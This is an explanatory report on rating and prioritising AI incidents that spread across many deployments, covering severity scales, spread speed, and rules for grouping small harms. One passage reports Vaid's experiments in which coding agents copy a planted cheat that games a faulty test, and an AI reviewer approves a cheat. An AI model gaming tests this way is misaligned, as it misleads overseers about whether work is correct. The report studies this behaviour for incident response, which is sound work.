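# Scoring and prioritising AI incidents that spread quickly across many deployments

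## What makes an AI incident fast-spreading

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system contributes to actual harm. Many incidents stay in one place, such as when a chatbot misleads one customer or a car hits one barrier. A fast-spreading incident reaches more people or systems by the hour, sometimes before anyone has measured the damage. This is likely with current AI because thousands of organisations run the same few models, and because AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) increasingly read and reuse one another's work. Responders with limited staff must decide which incident to handle first. Several methods rate how bad an AI incident is, but few rate how fast it spreads, and much of the available experience with speed comes from public health, cybersecurity and finance.

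### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual starting point is a set of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that narrowly failed to become an incident, and it counts as a hazard. The OECD uses these definitions to sort news reports into incidents and hazards in its public monitor (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

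The phrase "series of events" matters for spread because it can include small incidents that add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda also count harm from interactions between AI systems, including agents, even if no single system malfunctions on its own.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes a wider range of events. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows entries for any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. The editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true. For example, one entry on the database's front page in September 2026 concerned an AI note-taker that "reportedly" added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. The test for near harm is whether something outside the system prevented the injury. If a robot moves dangerously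 until a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but it usually does not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The robot that the worker stopped before it caused harm is an incident in the database but a hazard under the OECD's definition, so totals from the two are comparable only after adjusting for that difference. The database's wider definition suits early warning because proof of harm tends to arrive late. With the OECD's narrower definition, responders know whether they need to look for victims or only remove a danger.

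A deployment is one setting in which an AI system is used, such as a product, a customer's installation or a running agent. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. If OpenAI supplied the same chatbot to fifty insurers, there would be fifty deployments of one model. Hoffmann also notes that a single entry in the AI Incident Database can represent one harm or many, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how far an incident has spread.

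### How harm reaches many deployments

In common-cause spread, many deployments fail together because they share a model, an update or a component. For example, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes how an error in a foundation model (a large general model on which others build) can enter the calculations of all the insurers that use it at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it, across several sectors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains this using portfolio theory. When each agent runs its own model, a fault stays local and matters less as the number of agents grows, but when all the agents share one model, adding more does not dilute the fault. The paper relies on mathematical models with illustrative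 numbers, so it shows how the risk arises but not how large it is.

If an update introduced the fault, rolling back to the previous version stops common-cause spread, but only in the deployments that receive the rollback. Changing supplier may not help, because two vendors may resell the same underlying model, and even separately built models can fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weak models from the same company.

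In contagion, an affected system or agent passes the problem to others. For example, a coding agent copies a teammate's cheat from a shared record, and a third agent then copies it too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, produced this in the laboratory. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave every agent a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code failed and only a forbidden trick could pass. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

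Isolation stops contagion by cutting the affected agents, and whatever they have written, off from the others. A rollback would not have helped here, because every agent ran an unchanged released model. Catching the cheats was not enough either. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. In teams of 256 whose shared record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. Warnings reduced cheating but did not end it. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings and 30% where they stayed silent.

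These results show that contagion can happen, but they give much less evidence of how often it will. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. The models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Repeated misuse needs no link between the people or systems involved, because many people can exploit the same weakness independently. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of the chatbot Grok, whose users generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. The remedy is to fix the weakness, for instance by blocking that type of request, since banning one user doesn't prevent others from exploiting it. A rollback works only if a recent update introduced the weakness.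 Often that isn't the case, because in misuse, as Hoffmann defines it, the harmful intent lies with the user, and the model may be working much as its developer designed it.

Epidemiologists have long made a similar division. Columbia University's glossary of *types of epidemic* distinguishes outbreaks in which one source infects everybody at the same time, those in which a source such as polluted water infects people over a long period, and those that pass from person to person. This analogy has no obvious place for misuse, which spreads when thousands of strangers make the same choice. Insurers have also made a similar division. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, traces catastrophic losses to single points of failure, triggers that hit many customers together, and failures that emerge among many interacting agents.

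An incident can also be of more than one type. All the agents in Vaid's networks ran the same model, so the cheat passed from neighbour to neighbour among agents that were all susceptible in the same way. In such a case, a responder may need to isolate agents immediately and change the model later.

### Severity, reach, speed, urgency and priority

People often call an incident "serious" without saying whether they mean it is harmful, widespread, fast-spreading or urgent. A hypothetical case helps to separate these meanings.

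A company supplies a customer-service model to 2,000 online shops that sell kitchen appliances. It installs an update in batches, and the updated model starts telling some customers to clean their coffee machines with a mixture of bleach and descaler, which can give off chlorine gas. At noon 40 shops run the update, and the number is doubling every six hours. Across those shops, ten customers an hour follow the advice, and each loses one day to illness.

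Severity is how bad the harm is, by kind and amount, here one sick day per case. Reach is how many deployments or people are affected at a given moment, here 40 shops. Speed of spread, which some risk managers call velocity, is how fast reach grows. While growth is exponential, it can be expressed as a doubling time, here six hours. Urgency is how much additional harm each hour of delay causes, here ten sick days (ten customers at one sick day each). Priority is the incident's place in the queue for limited responders, here assumed to be first. The table changes one of these quantities at a time.

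| What is different at noon | Severity (sick days per case) | Reach (shops) | Doubling time | Urgency (sick days per hour of delay) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 40 | 6 hours | 10 | First |
| The gas does more damage, but only two customers an hour follow the advice | 5 | 40 | 6 hours | 10 | First |
| Twice as many shops run the update, each half as busy | 1 | 80 | 6 hours | 10 | First |
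| The company installs the update in larger batches | 1 | 40 | 3 hours | 10 | First |
| A sale triples the number of customers who follow the advice | 1 | 40 | 6 hours | 30 | First |
| An unrelated incident costing 50 sick days an hour joins the queue | 1 | 40 | 6 hours | 10 | Second |

Urgency can stay the same when severity or reach changes, because it also depends on exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. For example, an incident can reach more shops without changing the hourly damage if each shop has fewer conversations.

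The larger batches do not change the noon figures for reach and urgency, but by midnight the two rollouts differ widely. With a six-hour doubling time, 160 shops run the update, and an hour's delay adds 40 sick days if customers keep following the advice at the same rate per shop. With a three-hour doubling time, the figures are 640 shops and 160 sick days. A noon rating that left out speed would have rated the two rollouts the same. Speed is easy to leave out. For example, OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an explainer on its definitions, lists severity, scale, the potential to recur and reversibility among the dimensions of harm, but does not mention speed.

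An incident can also remain just as severe after it stops being urgent. Once containment (the action that stops further spread, here a rollback in every shop) has worked, the people already ill are no better and still need help, but an hour's delay in investigating the update no longer adds new cases.

### Why outage ratings fit badly

Software companies commonly rank incidents on a scale from "sev-0", a total outage, down to "sev-4" or "sev-5". Teams that run AI products tend to adopt this scale, which engineers designed for services that either respond or fail.

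An outage scale can rank AI harms in nearly the reverse of the right order. It puts a chatbot going offline for thousands of users at or near the top, while Atherton and McGregor leave such an event out of the AI Incident Database unless someone documents consequential harm. Air Canada's chatbot caused harm without an outage when it invented a refund policy and courts held the airline to it, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts.

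A language model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so testers can miss an error that affects many users. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of an error that appears 30% of the time, which looks minor in spot checks but behaves like a major failure at scale. Rarer errors are harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a service that receives the question a million times a day will give the dangerous answer about 1,000 times. Determining whether an incident is still happening therefore requires an error rate and a sample size, because a single successful test is weak evidence that it has stopped.

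Harmful answers also look like normal service. The coffee-machine advice arrives promptly, in good English and in the expected format, and is not counted as an error. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Users often had to report the bad answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, and the data are now old. Even so, a monitor that counts failed calls can't detect harm done by successful ones. The paper's example monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, which is a sensible test for an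 outage but misses bad answers.

The harm itself often falls outside the operator's view. Gomez and colleagues tested escalation rules (rules for passing an incident to people with more authority) on ten AI incidents and found cases in which the developer could see the dangerous output but not its consequences. Exposure is also hard to see. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that outsiders rarely know how many people use a given system or how many decisions it automates. Failed requests show how far an outage extends, but in the coffee-machine case somebody has to link a patient's cough at a clinic to a shop's chat window.

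### Which incident first, and on what evidence

A team, a company or an authority has to decide which incident to act on first, and on what evidence. Each has different evidence and different ways to act. The supplier's on-call team has the update history, may have the chat logs, and can roll the model back. A shop has customer complaints and can switch its chatbot off. A health authority may see a cluster of gas poisonings and can warn the public even if it doesn't know that a chatbot is involved. At noon, probably none of them knows the severity, the reach and the doubling time together.

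Responders still have to choose whether to act or wait. Waiting allows more harm, with ten sick days in the first hour and more in each hour after it. Acting too early can cause a needless rollback in 2,000 shops or pull a team away from a worse incident. Responders therefore want evidence of whether the harm is growing, as well as how large it is. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, civil society and universities, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. For an incident that doubles every few hours, even a rough answer at noon may be more useful than a precise one the next morning.

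## How severity scales rate harm

Of the quantities a responder wants at noon, severity has the best-developed scales, several of them made for AI. One belongs to the AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that rates the entries in the AI Incident Database. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

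### The MIT scale and its origin

The tracker rates each incident separately in 13 categories of harm, from level 1 (Negligible) to level 5 (Catastrophic). Ten categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Four cover damage to infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other six are physical harm to people, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, and violations of privacy, of democratic norms and of human or civil rights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

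CSET supplied the kinds of harm but not the amounts. The framework in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* leaves severity and spread to future versions. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, turned the categories into a severity scale with criteria that a rater can check, such as sums of money. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published a full set of descriptors for the ten original categories, in a version adapted for a survey of experts. Three of them read, in shortened form:

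| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
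| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy |

On the severity scale that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used for their survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap just below the catastrophic level. They first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot with six experts, partly because estimates of existing cybercrime damage already exceeded that figure. They accepted the resulting gap rather than add a sixth level.

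The bands are wide, and not every rating rises with the number of people harmed. The privacy rating does, but non-fatal injuries stay at level 2 however many people suffer them. In the coffee-machine case, ten poisoned customers and ten thousand would get the same physical rating unless somebody died. A responder who watched only that rating would see no change as the update spread from 40 shops to 640.

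### Rating one incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of general-purpose AI systems. A rater first lists the harms documented in the reports, here a direct financial loss. The amount falls between $1 million and $100 million, so financial loss gets level 3. Categories with no reported harm get level 1. If a later report showed that the fraudsters had also taken the identifiable records of 5,000 people, privacy would rise from 1 to 3. For a single overall rating, Saeri and colleagues told their experts to use the highest level in any category, which here is 3 with or without the stolen records.

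*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces a few of the tracker's ratings. For direct physical harm, the tracker rates a 2018 incident that harmed warehouse workers at level 2 and one from the same year that harmed an aircraft's passengers and crew at level 4. It also rates indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, so each incident has three ratings per category.

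### How a language model assigns the ratings

A language model rates the incidents, and no panel of experts reads all 1,600. In the version that Mylius described in April 2025, a program queried Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first query, the model summarised the incident from the press and other reports in the database and listed the harms by category. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm. The program left the reports' commentary out of the second query because Mylius had found that it caused misclassifications. It also stored a short justification for each decision so that people could trace mistakes. The firm Arcola AI now runs the pipeline.

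Mylius's spot-checks suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. With a two-level error, the $25.6 million scam would be rated negligible or catastrophic. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on the wording of reports than in those with numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It has not yet published the figures, and its overview of the tracker still describes systematic validation as incomplete.

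Mengesha and colleagues tested a model on a related task, deciding whether incidents matched a monitoring question. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In both categories below, the model agreed with humans more, on average, than humans agreed with each other. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, average kappa was 0.69 between model and human and 0.56 between humans, and for chatbots it was 0.81 and 0.68. However, the comparison rests on only a few pairs of raters, and matching an incident to a question is a different task from rating its severity.

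*MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model rate harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and counted level 2 or above as harmful. The model agreed with two experts' yes-or-no verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, because chance alone would have produced much of that agreement. The test did not check whether the model can tell a 3 from a 4.

Human raters also disagree about severity. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, compared several coders' judgements on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases. For triage, a one-level difference in severity is therefore weak evidence that one incident is worse than another, though a three-level difference is much harder to attribute to rater disagreement.

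The tracker's makers also acknowledge limits to the scale. It rates single incidents, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses (a later section covers adding up small harms). Reporting is voluntary, and its quality varies. Negligible, or level 1, includes cases with no reported harm of that type. On the first day of a fast-spreading incident, a level 1 rating may therefore mean only that journalists have not yet found a victim.

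### Why levels don't add up

The levels are ordinal, so they rank incidents by severity but don't measure how far apart they are. Level 4 is worse than level 2 but not twice as bad. In financial loss, a level 4 incident costs at least 100 times as much as a level 2 incident and can cost a million times as much. Two losses of $300,000 are each level 2. Adding their levels gives 4, which stands for at least $100 million, but the losses total $600,000, which is still level 2.

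Averages have the same problem, and so does any score that multiplies levels by weights. Take three hypothetical incidents:

| Incident | Physical | Financial | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a drug-dosing tool's error kills 150 people | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B: a benefits chatbot's errors injure a few people, cost $5 million and expose 50,000 people's data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C: the same dosing error as in A, plus a loss of $5 million | 4 | 3 | 1 |

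With equal weights, A scores 6 and B scores 8, so the chatbot incident ranks above the one with 150 deaths. If physical harm counts twice as much as the others, they tie. If it counts three times as much, A scores 14 and B scores 12, so A ranks higher.

Changing the labels can also reverse the ranking of A and B, even with equal weights. Labelling the levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead of 1 to 5 keeps them in the same order, but A then scores 1,002 and B scores 210. Anyone who adds or averages levels therefore has to explain why the gaps between the numbers match the gaps in harm.

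### Combining several harms

Many incidents cause more than one type of harm, so several ratings often have to be combined into one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of reported incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. There are three common ways to combine the ratings.

Saeri and colleagues told their experts to take the worst rating. *AIRA-F a first attempt at an AI risk scoring framework*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, instead adds up weighted harms, giving double weight to three of its seven factors, including physical safety. Its author calls it "purely heuristic" in *Looking for feedback on proposed AI health risk scoring*.

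The third way is to start from the dominant harm, the one with the highest weight, and count it in full. The other harms together add half their summed weight, up to a fixed maximum. Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification with Diminishing-Contribution Context Modeling* proposes this method for AI security incidents. It then adjusts the score for context, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. The paper reports no test on real incidents.

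To compare the three, suppose levels 1 to 5 are worth 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 points, and the lesser harms can add at most 25. These numbers are invented for the example.

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the worst | 60 | 30 | 60 | A and C tie, then B |
| Add all harms | 60 | 70 | 90 | C, B, A |
| Anchor on the dominant harm | 60 | 50 | 75 | C, A, B |

Using only the worst rating keeps the chatbot incident (B) below the incidents with deaths, but it rates C the same as A despite C's extra $5 million loss. An incident can also spread into new kinds of harm without its rating changing. Adding the ratings together puts C above A, but it also puts B above A.

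The anchored score avoids both results, partly because of its cap. An incident whose worst harm is worth 30 points can score at most 55, however many lesser harms it includes, so it always ranks below an incident with a single severe harm, which scores 60. Someone still has to choose the points, the discount and the cap. A team can avoid those choices by sorting incidents by their worst level of harm and breaking ties by the next worst, which also gives the order C, A, B.

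### What AI Harmonics does with ordinal ratings

Two related studies use patterns across many incidents to prioritise categories of harm rather than individual incidents. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) adapted a measure for AI harms from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and checked it against a cyber-risk index.

Vei and colleagues tried their method on 816 expert annotations from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The annotations were made in March and April 2024, and each names a category of harm and the group harmed. Vei and colleagues then ranked the nine groups, rather than the types of harm, by how serious harm to each would be. In their illustrative ranking, artists and content creators are lowest at 1, vulnerable groups are at 7, government is at 8 and the general public is at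 9.

Each category's score, called AIH, is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of annotations against the rank of the group, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A category scores higher if more of its annotations concern highly ranked groups. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73 each. Autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harm (0.51) scored lowest.

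AIH equals the average rank minus one half, divided by the number of ranks. If half of a category's annotations have rank 6 and half have rank 9, the average is 7.5 and AIH is 7 divided by 9, or 0.78. Averaging ranks treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, so the objection to averaging levels applies to AIH too, although Vei and colleagues present it as free of assumptions about distance.

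When Vei and colleagues swapped randomly chosen neighbouring ranks up to five times, the order of the categories hardly changed, with correlations of 0.97 or more. Deleting 80% of the annotations at random left the same categories at the top and bottom. But more drastic reordering has a large effect, and physical harm can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on how the nine groups are ranked. AIH scores therefore depend heavily on the chosen order of victims, and an authority that used AIH would need to defend that order first.

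### What the Lorenz zonoid study found

Giudici and colleagues applied AIH and a second method to the MIT tracker's ratings. Their data, exported on 10 June 2026, covered 1,498 incidents and ten categories, with direct, indirect and inferred ratings for each. Here AIH uses the severity levels instead of a ranking of victims. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest (0.359) and environmental damage lowest (0.250).

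The second method uses the Lorenz zonoid, a many-dimensional version of the curve behind the Gini coefficient. For each category, Giudici and colleagues count incidents in a table with five rows, one per severity level, and three columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For every possible selection of rows, they calculate its share of the five rows and its share of each column's incidents. Plotted as points, these shares outline a solid, the zonoid, which is larger when incidents are concentrated in a few severity levels. A Gini-type index then expresses this concentration as one number.

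Environmental damage now came first, at 0.461, and malicious content last, at 0.359. The order reversed because nearly all the environmental ratings are at level 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* notes that only one incident in the tracker has a direct environmental rating above Negligible. The formula would give 0.462 if every incident in a category were Negligible, and also if every incident were Catastrophic, because the index doesn't account for which severity level each row represents.

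Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, more incidents or more victims, but they suggest that it can help identify categories that need more attention in planning. That suggestion is hard to accept for deciding what to handle first, since a category can rank highest because almost none of its incidents did any harm. The AIH scores from the same data are more useful, though the reservation about averages still applies.

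### Vulnerable victims

Many people would rate an incident higher if it hurt children or patients. The practical argument is that they may be less able to notice a bad answer, refuse it or recover from it, so the same fault can do them more damage. Chlorine gas that gives a healthy adult a cough could put a child with asthma in hospital. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

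This argument is strongest before anyone knows the outcome. If the updated model is running in shops that sell to care homes, a responder has reason to expect worse injuries and can raise the provisional rating. Once the hospital has reported, the physical rating already includes the child's worse injury, and raising it again would count the child's vulnerability twice. Multiplying a level is even riskier, because a factor of 1.5 turns level 2 into level 3, which would rate a child's injury as a death.

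Another argument is moral: equal injuries matter more when the victim had less power to avoid them. The objection about double counting does not defeat this argument, but the argument is a judgement about fairness, not a measurement. A scale can keep that judgement visible by recording vulnerability separately. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Annotator 1* does this with a field for whether the incident involved a minor, next to the level of harm. The MIT scale does it partly, with a category for child sexual exploitation. With a separate field, a team can openly decide to prioritise children, and others can see how much that decision changed the queue.

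### Value judgements in a common scale

A wider objection is that any common scale hides choices of this kind. In MIT FutureTech's descriptors, level 3 covers one death, a loss of $1 million and systematic voter suppression. Saeri and colleagues ask in their own paper how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and concede that the levels may not match. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with 1 million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million. The rubric also has no column for harm to animals or AI systems, and this omission is a value judgement too.

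Mylius claims only that levels measure relative severity within each category, not that they are equivalent across categories. This caution leaves little room for a single overall rating. Even taking the worst of several ratings assumes that a 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for physical harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) does state equivalences. It sets a range of deaths for each of its six levels and converts that range into damages in dollars, lost jobs and other harms. Because these exchange rates are explicit, readers who find them offensive can argue for others.

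A team with two incidents and one free engineer has to compare unlike harms, with or without a scale. It can find out where the comparison depends on values. In the example above, C is at least as bad as A in every category, so no positive weights rank A above C. The order of A and B does depend on the weights, so that choice should go to somebody with the authority to make it.

### Near misses and potential harm

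Scales also differ on harm that almost happened. On the older scale in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an incident is Severe if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". On the MIT scale, an event with no reported harm is Negligible. If a worker switched off a robot just before it would have hit someone, the incident could therefore rate near the top of the CSETv0 scale and at the bottom of the MIT scale.

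Severity is also hard to compare across databases because they include different events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AIAAIC includes events that only potentially cause harm. If raters score such events as Negligible, a database that includes more of them will have a lower average severity, even if the actual harm is the same.

It is better to rate realised harm and potential harm separately. Neither single rating of the robot helps a responder much, because Level 1 leaves out the danger and Severe groups an unhurt worker with a dead one. CSET separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Perset and Aranda use separate scales: incident, serious incident and disaster for actual harm, and hazard and serious hazard for potential harm. On the MIT levels, the robot would get 1 for realised harm and 3 for potential harm, since it could have killed one person.

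The potential rating needs a limit, because people can imagine almost any event ending in catastrophe. One workable limit is to rate what would probably have happened if whatever prevented the harm had failed, and to record what that was. In the robot's case, a worker within reach of the switch prevented the harm.

When deployments share a model, the same question has to cover all of them. Suppose a shop assistant sees the bleach advice a customer is reading and stops the customer from mixing the bleach. Realised harm in that shop is level 1. But 39 other shops are running the same update at noon, and most of their customers are reading the advice at home with nobody to stop them.

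## When many small harms count as one incident

Those 40 shops may have one incident or many, depending on whether the harms are counted together. Suppose the updated model also invents a warranty, and 1,000 customers each pay $1,200 for a repair they believed was free. Each loss is level 1 on the MIT scale because it is under $10,000, but together the losses come to $1.2 million, which is level 3. A supplier that alerts its managers at level 3 would alert them immediately if it filed the losses as one incident, but not if it filed them as 1,000.

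Current laws mostly result in a separate file for each small incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining incidents. The EU AI Act acknowledges that risks can spread at scale but doesn't explain how to detect a pattern of small incidents.

### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photos those people had posted. Thousands of users did this without coordinating, so it counts as repeated misuse.

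The rate of 6,700 images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who analysed the images Grok's account posted to X over 24 hours. Her figure covers images "identified as sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a longer version of the same report, dates the analysis to 5 and 6 January and adds that the other top five websites for such content averaged 79 an hour.

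Gomez and colleagues describe this as about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. That goes further than Oh's count, because the figure is an average over one day and suggestive images are not always non-consensual. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) gives the peak only as thousands an hour.

OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a larger estimate of around 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors. It is an entry in OECD's public monitor, with an AI-generated summary. Over 12 days, that estimate averages more than 10,000 images an hour. Either the two counts cover different things or the day in Oh's count was not the peak. The monitor lists all 3 million images as one incident.

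X did less well when it treated the harm as a series of individual complaints. Many victims told Fortune (2026) that X had not answered their reports and that the images were still online. Even at Oh's lower rate, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images. The company first limited image generation and editing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported its announcement on 14 January that it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. That measure addressed the shared weakness, which removing images one by one could not do.

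### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, cited in Raicu's commentary for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, so the estimate amounts to about 560,000 people a week.

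Gomez and colleagues round this to 500,000 and include suicidal ideation, which OpenAI estimates separately. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Adding the three figures would double-count users who show more than one kind of sign.

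These figures don't count people whom ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have had the same symptoms without it, and some of the flagged users may be well. OpenAI accepts false positives to miss fewer real cases, and even a small error rate matters when a condition is rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, that would be about 400,000 of the 800 million users. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

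There is still reason to look for a pattern across cases. Gomez and colleagues cite reports of hospitalisations and deaths connected with chatbot use, but it is usually impossible to tell from a single conversation whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot. They suggest asking instead whether a type of interaction produces harm more often than a baseline, which requires many cases.

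### Rules for grouping incidents

Gomez and colleagues propose a grouping rule made for AI, as one step in a longer procedure for deciding when to escalate an incident internationally. An assessor first checks whether a new incident shares a root cause with an earlier incident or near miss. If it does, and the related event falls within a set time window, the assessor rates the total harm of the cluster. The window depends on the type of cause:

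| Shared cause | What the incidents have in common | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model, training data, programming interface or other component | About 30 days |
| Contextual | A similar use or group of users across different systems, such as companion chatbots | About 60 days |
| Capability | The same behaviour in separately built models, such as excessive agreement with users | About 90 days |

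The longer windows give people time to notice a pattern across several companies. But a fixed window can split a slow pattern. If a component fails every five weeks, the assessor treats each failure as new, whereas if it fails every four weeks, each failure falls within the previous one's window and the cluster could stay open indefinitely.

For fast-spreading incidents, recognising the shared cause matters more than the time window. The coffee-machine cases all occur within hours of one another, but somebody still has to trace them to the same update. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that investigators need monitoring that preserves an incident's technical and organisational context. For the coffee machines, that means recording at least the model version, the shop and the conversation.

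At the triage stage, a single provider can reliably match only technical causes. The other two types require data from several companies, and so probably a central body. Even that may not be enough. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado describe state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence agencies and journalists.

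The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a comparable rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a firm must treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Gomez and colleagues describe the first two conditions as alternatives in one passage, but the regulation requires all three. If the first two were alternatives, two unrelated failures within six months could be grouped together.

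DORA's word "apparent" is useful for AI because it lets a firm group incidents before it has proved their cause. Other parts of the rule would work badly for AI. Firms must check for recurring incidents only once a month, while the coffee-machine update would reach all 2,000 shops in about 34 hours. The rule also groups incidents only within a single firm, because its stated purpose is to reveal weaknesses in that firm's incident and risk management. If a shared chatbot failed once at each of fifty insurers, no insurer would have a recurring incident. An AI rule would need the supplier or an authority to group incidents across customers.

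### Why several level 3 ratings trigger no alert

Grouping did not fully solve the problem in either the Grok or the ChatGPT case. Gomez and colleagues tested both cases against the ten original categories of the MIT scale, and each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. Their severity threshold requires level 4 or 5 in at least one category, so an incident at level 3 in four categories falls below it, just as an incident at level 3 in one category does.

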